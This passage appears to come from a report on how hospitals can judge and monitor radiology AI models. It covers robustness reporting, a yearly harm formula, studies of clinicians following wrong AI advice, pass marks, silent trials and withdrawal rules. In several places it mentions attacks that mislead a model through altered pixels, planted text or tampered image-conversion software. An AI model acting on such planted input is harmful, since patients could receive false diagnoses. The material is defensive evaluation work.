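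Regulators could fix most of this without choosing a pass mark, by requiring every robustness claim to state the attack, its budget, the number of steps, the clean accuracy and the denominator. The EU could add these details through its harmonised standards, which are technical documents that developers can follow to show compliance. Taylor Wessing links the new fixed dates to the state of those standards, so the standards may still be open to change. The FDA could add the same items to its list for public summaries before it finalises the draft.

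## Deciding whether and how to use the model in clinical work

Regulators set no pass mark for robustness, so each hospital has to decide whether a model's test results are good enough. The same result may be acceptable for one use but not another, because the harm from a wrong answer depends on who acts on it and whether anyone checks it first.

### Turning test results into risk

A hospital can estimate the yearly harm from each weakness as

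$$H = N \times f \times m \times r \times s$$

where N is the number of cases a year, f is how often the input occurs, m is how often the model then fails, r is how often the reader misses the model's error, and s is the severity of the result. Robustness tests measure only m.

The figures in this table are invented for illustration. They describe a hospital that uses a model to draft reports on chest X-rays.

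| | Attack that hides a serious finding | Degraded image |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays a year | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| How often the input occurs | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 20 |
| How often the model then misses a finding | 75% | 4% |
| How often the radiologist misses the error | 60% | 60% |
| Severity, in points | 10 | 1 |
| Expected harm a year | 9 points | 120 points |

Degraded images cause about 13 times as much harm as attacks because they are much more common. The model fails far more often under attack, and each failure is more serious. But even if every attack succeeded and no radiologist noticed, the harm from attacks would be only 20 points.

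Nobody knows how often attacks will happen, so a hospital should estimate how many would change its decision. At this hospital, about 27 attacks a year would do as much harm as degraded images. That many separate intrusions seems unlikely, but one intruder who controlled the software that converts images for the model could reach that number in a day. If one in ten of the hospital's roughly 274 daily X-rays shows a serious finding, the attack would affect about 27 such X-rays. The hospital should therefore protect that software even if attacks on single images look negligible.

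The formula counts every error that reaches the final report, including findings the radiologist would have missed anyway. To decide whether to use the model at all, a hospital needs to compare reading with and without it and count the errors the model prevents.

### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

Radiologists are more likely to miss a cancer when they use an AI tool that has missed it. In a pilot study from the University of Nottingham, ten readers interpreted 60 mammography cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas. The tool missed 14 cancers. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) to 39% (five or six), according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

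False alarms did less damage. On healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, specificity was 39% with the tool and 21% without it. This suggests that an attack that hides disease is more dangerous than one that invents it, at least when a radiologist checks the result.

All the readers worked without AI first, so both changes could also have occurred because they became less willing to recall women in the second round. The eye-tracking results only partly support the idea that readers looked less carefully. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, a small difference. AuntMinnie reports that fixations on these cases were also shorter, but the conference abstract, *Automation bias in action* (2026), gives the same figures for false alarms.

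In a 2026 study in *European Radiology*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI ratings of how suspicious each one looked. The researchers had deliberately shifted 30% of the ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed it in 65 of 180 altered cases (36.1%), according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. When they read the mammogram first, they still moved from a correct rating towards the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

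Pesapane, who led the study, recommends in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that radiologists read the image before opening the AI output, and calls this the easiest available protection against anchoring. The study's figures suggest that this protects very little by itself. It is still worth doing because it gives the hospital a record of what the radiologist thought before seeing the AI's advice.

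Heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI cut the two rates to 17.8% and 17.2%. But the radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the last of three sessions with the same mammograms, so practice may explain part of the improvement. An older study by Jabbour and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations. Clinicians' accuracy was 61.7% with biased AI predictions alone and 63.9% with explanations added, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

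A hospital can't assume the rate will be 36% in its own clinic, because half of the mammograms in the *European Radiology* study showed cancer and the AI was wrong far more often than a product in clinical use should be. Radiologists who rarely see a tool make mistakes may trust it more, so the rate in practice could be higher.

Generative models can also explain their answers, and the format may affect how often radiologists follow a wrong answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases with CT or MRI images.

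| What the radiologist saw | Cases GPT-4 got wrong | How often radiologists gave its wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| A single diagnosis | 5 of 20 | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4 of 20 | 30% |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses | 7 of 20 | 63–80% |

The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. Ranked lists look much more dangerous, but each rate comes from only a few cases. GPT-4 also did not get the same cases wrong in every format, so the lists may have contained mistakes that were easier to believe. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, but step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats.

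A persuasive explanation makes readers more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is right. Song and colleagues tested this with ten readers and 100 chest cases (AuntMinnie, *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*). Better explanations raised the odds that a reader would accept a wrong suggestion by 71%, while greater expertise lowered them by 46%. In one case, four of five readers accepted the wrong tumour diagnosis. The surgical video study suggests that a model misled by planted text may write a convincing argument for the attacker's diagnosis, so explanations are a weak defence against this kind of attack.

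Experience reduces the harm from wrong AI advice but does not eliminate it. In an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with advice from a simulated AI. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

Training may not fully protect physicians from a model's errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases, and their diagnostic scores were 14 points lower than those of the physicians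 offered unaltered advice. If the whole difference came from those three cases, it was about 28 points on them.

Warnings can recover some of this loss. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians evaluated six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, averaged across three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). These ratings would be less useful against a transfer attack that works on all the models, or on unusual anatomy, where many models make the same mistake.

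Clinicians may also have a legal reason to go along with the model. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on research indicating that doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit if they disagree with AI. A hospital that relies on radiologists to overrule the model should make clear that it will support them when they do.

### Whether benchmark failures matter under supervision

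Developers can reasonably object that benchmark failures predict little about supervised use, because studies of that use have mostly found no harm. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, followed 11,980 radiograph readings in a 12-hospital system where radiologists edited AI drafts. Average reporting time fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Reviewers who didn't know which reports had started as AI drafts found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the AI-assisted reports and 16 of an equal number written before the system was introduced.

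More recent results are even better. Aidoc's preliminary study of its drafting tool covered more than 20,000 cases, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Reviewers found clinically important discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports written with the tool and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-ray reports, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%. The company released these figures itself, so they need independent confirmation.

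The most detailed evidence comes from a randomised trial in pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Among 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with AI help, 477 changed from wrong to right. The AI was wrong in 120 cases, and pathologists changed only 12 correct diagnoses to match it, about one for every 40 they corrected.

But the same trial shows how average accuracy can hide harm in the cases where the AI is wrong. There were 120 such cases, and the pathologists' final diagnosis matched the AI's in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had already been wrong without help. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right alone and became wrong after seeing the AI's diagnosis. Since pathologists were right alone in at most 39 of the 120 cases, the wrong advice changed a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one at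 least 31% of the time, similar to the rate in the *European Radiology* study. The tool caused little harm overall because it was rarely wrong, so it would cause more in a group of patients on whom it often fails.

Live studies also contain few unusual cases. Reviewers in Huang and colleagues' study checked 400 reports that radiologists had written with AI drafts. A sample that size would include, on average, less than one case of horseshoe kidney. A hospital should therefore weight live studies more heavily than benchmarks when estimating accuracy on ordinary cases, but test rare inputs separately.

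### What each failure means for four uses

| Use | Altered pixels or planted text | Below-chance pair accuracy | Unusual anatomy or degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting urgent cases | An urgent scan loses its priority, or a harmless one jumps the queue | The order may have little to do with the finding | Some urgent scans wait longer |
| Drafting reports | The draft omits or invents a finding | A moderate concern if the radiologist rewrites the draft | The draft describes normal anatomy that isn't there |
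| Second reading | The model wrongly reassures the radiologist | The second opinion adds little | The model may miss the cases where help is most needed |
| Answering patients | The patient may act on a false answer | Enough to rule out this use | Nobody corrects the error |

**Sorting urgent cases.** If the model misses an urgent case, it mainly causes a delay, provided that radiologists still read every scan promptly. Huang and colleagues tested whether their model's drafts could be used to detect unexpected pneumothorax that needed urgent attention. The system raised flags a median of 24 seconds after the scan, whereas radiologists notified the clinical team after a median of 24.5 minutes. A scan that the system failed to flag would not have had this earlier alert.

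False alarms matter just as much. Only 33 of 97,651 scans met the study's criteria for an urgent pneumothorax, and the system flagged 24 of them, with a specificity of 99.9%. At 99% specificity, it would have raised about 976 false alarms. A model that answers "yes" to nearly every question about a finding would flag almost everyone and leave the queue unsorted. A paired test can reveal that fault, but the hospital also has to measure false alarms on its own mix of patients.

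Low pair accuracy matters less when the model drafts reports, because the radiologist also looks at the image and can supply the correct finding. Drafting also doesn't require the model to answer yes-or-no questions, and LLaVA-Med v1.5 did much better on ProbMed when it described the image first. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists judged 97.4% of sentences in AI reports to be free of errors, compared with 97.7% in radiologists' original reports.

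If radiologists sign most drafts unchanged, the hospital should judge the model almost as strictly as one that works unsupervised. In Huang and colleagues' study, the edits to a typical chest draft amounted to about 31% of its words, which suggests that the radiologists did rewrite the drafts. The most dangerous errors are omissions, because no false sentence prompts the radiologist to look again.

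Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, planted errors in half of the drafts for 20 chest CT scans. With these drafts, three readers finished faster and made no more serious errors than they did with a standard template. But they made only about eight such errors in 30 reports written with drafts and 11 in 29 written without them, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

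A model used as a second reader to check a radiologist's work should be able to add a finding for review but not remove one. A false "no" then can't erase a cancer the radiologist has reported, although the model may still miss one that the radiologist also missed. Inexperienced readers stand to gain the most from correct advice and lose the most from wrong advice, according to *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, so they need closer supervision when using such a model.

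The risk is greater if the model replaces one of two human readers. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that prospective trials suggest AI can cut radiologists' workload by up to 44% in some screening programmes while keeping detection at an acceptable level. A hospital that reduces workload this way also loses a reader who might have caught the model's mistake.

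**Answering patients.** When a model answers a patient directly, r is close to 1 because no clinician sees the error. This use is already plausible. Patients view nearly half of radiology reports before the doctor who ordered the scan, and some ask AI models to help interpret them, according to Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026). Current general models may be much better than the ones in the published tests, but a hospital should ask for evidence of that. On *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a set of difficult cases, leading general models from 2025 scored about 30% and expert radiologists 83%.

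A patient can also mislead the model without meaning to. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, six models became markedly less accurate when simulated patients described their symptoms in a biased way. That study used written medical questions, but the surgical video study found a similar weakness when a false sentence accompanied an image. A model with below-chance pair accuracy should not give patients unsupervised yes-or-no answers about findings.

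### Setting pass marks

The pass marks proposed here are judgements, not established standards. A hospital should set its own before it sees the results, so that nobody can adjust them to fit a favoured product.

For pair accuracy, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval should be above the chance baseline. With a 25% baseline, a model must get at least 171 of 600 pairs right (28.5%). On a smaller test such as MediConfusion, it would need 56 of 176 (31.8%), so Gemini 2.0 Flash's 29.55% would not pass.

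Beating chance shows only that the model makes some use of the image. A model that answers without supervision needs to meet a far stricter standard, such as matching clinicians on the same pairs. In Lotfinia and colleagues' study, the best VLM got only about half as many pairs right as the better radiologist probably would have.

The lower end of the confidence interval for robust accuracy should be above the constant-answer floor, the score for always giving the most common answer. If the answer to 60% of 500 questions is "no", a model would need at least 322 right answers under attack (64.4%). The hospital should apply this test to every attack in its threat model. If the model fails for one attack, the hospital can still use it where file checks or access limits reliably block that attack.

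Accuracy on images of **unusual anatomy** should be no more than 10 points lower than on typical images. Medical students had a gap of 8 points in Mayer and colleagues' study, so people with little radiology experience can meet this limit. The hospital also needs to set a minimum accuracy on typical images, because without one a model as weak as Gemma 3 4B could pass.

A hospital needs about 230 matched pairs of typical and unusual images to be confident that the accuracy gap is below 10 points, assuming that the observed gap is 5 points and the model gets exactly one image right in 15% of pairs. A hospital that can't collect enough cases should tell radiologists that nobody has shown the model to work on unusual anatomy, and ask them to check such anatomy without relying on the model's draft.

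### Silent trials and retesting

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the model processes real scans but clinicians don't see its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project that began this way and used the results to choose settings and prepare its safety documents. Hospitals have to work out many of the details themselves because formal guidance on silent trials is lacking, according to the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*.

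These trials are slow when the finding is rare. Huang and colleagues' silent test of pneumothorax alerts lasted 80 days and included only 33 relevant cases. Sensitivity was 72.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 85%. Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points either way would take about 300 cases, or roughly two years at the same 12 hospitals.

A silent trial is also unlikely to include an attack or much unusual anatomy. The tester can test these cases by sending altered copies of old scans through the same software, marking the copies so that they can't enter a patient's record. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* advises researchers to document stress tests on severe metal artefacts and abnormal anatomy before they move from silent to live use.

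Silent trials can't show how clinicians will respond to the model or whether it will save them time, as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out about pathology tools. Before putting the model into clinical use, a hospital can measure r with its own radiologists by planting errors in drafts for old cases. These errors should include omissions, and the radiologists should read the same cases with and without the drafts, in random order.

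Testers should rerun the tests after each model update and after any change to the prompt, image conversion or resolution setting. Besides measuring overall accuracy, they should count how many answers differ between the old and new versions, beyond the ordinary variation between runs. If the model has been fine-tuned, pixel attacks need new perturbations, because those made for the old weights may no longer be the most harmful.

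A hospital that uses a general model over the internet should ask the provider to keep the version fixed. The hospital can also send the model the same 100 test images every week to detect unannounced changes quickly. It should not give the provider the correct answers, since the provider could train the model on them.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

Pesapane recommends recording every case in which the radiologist rejects the model's finding or accepts it over their own. After a year, the record can show where the model fails on local patients. It won't include errors that both missed, so the hospital also needs someone to reread a random sample of scans without seeing the draft or the first report.

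The share of drafts that radiologists approve without changes is another useful signal. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a study by Hong and colleagues in which this share rose considerably as five radiologists reviewed AI reports on 756 chest X-rays. The researchers suggested that the radiologists had gained confidence in the model. If the share rises while a hospital's model stays the same, radiologists may be checking the drafts less carefully, and the hospital should repeat the test with planted errors.

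Counting corrections to signed reports is too insensitive to serve as the main check. Huang and colleagues found 17 corrections in 11,980 AI-assisted reports, so if the rate doubled, a hospital would see only 17 more in about 12,000 reports.

Before the model goes live, a hospital should write down when it will suspend it. Suppose reviewers reread 200 random cases a month and normally find serious omissions in four (2%). Ten or more would occur by chance less than once in 100 months, so ten is a reasonable threshold for suspending the model. The hospital should also suspend it after a confirmed attack that reached a patient's report, an unexplained change in its results on the weekly test images, or an update that scores below a pass mark.

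After an attack, staff should rerun the affected scans from the archived originals and have radiologists read them again without the model. The software has to store the model version and settings with every report so that staff know what produced each answer. The hospital also needs radiologists who can still work at full speed and accuracy without help. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when they lose AI assistance, so the hospital has good reason to schedule regular sessions without the model.
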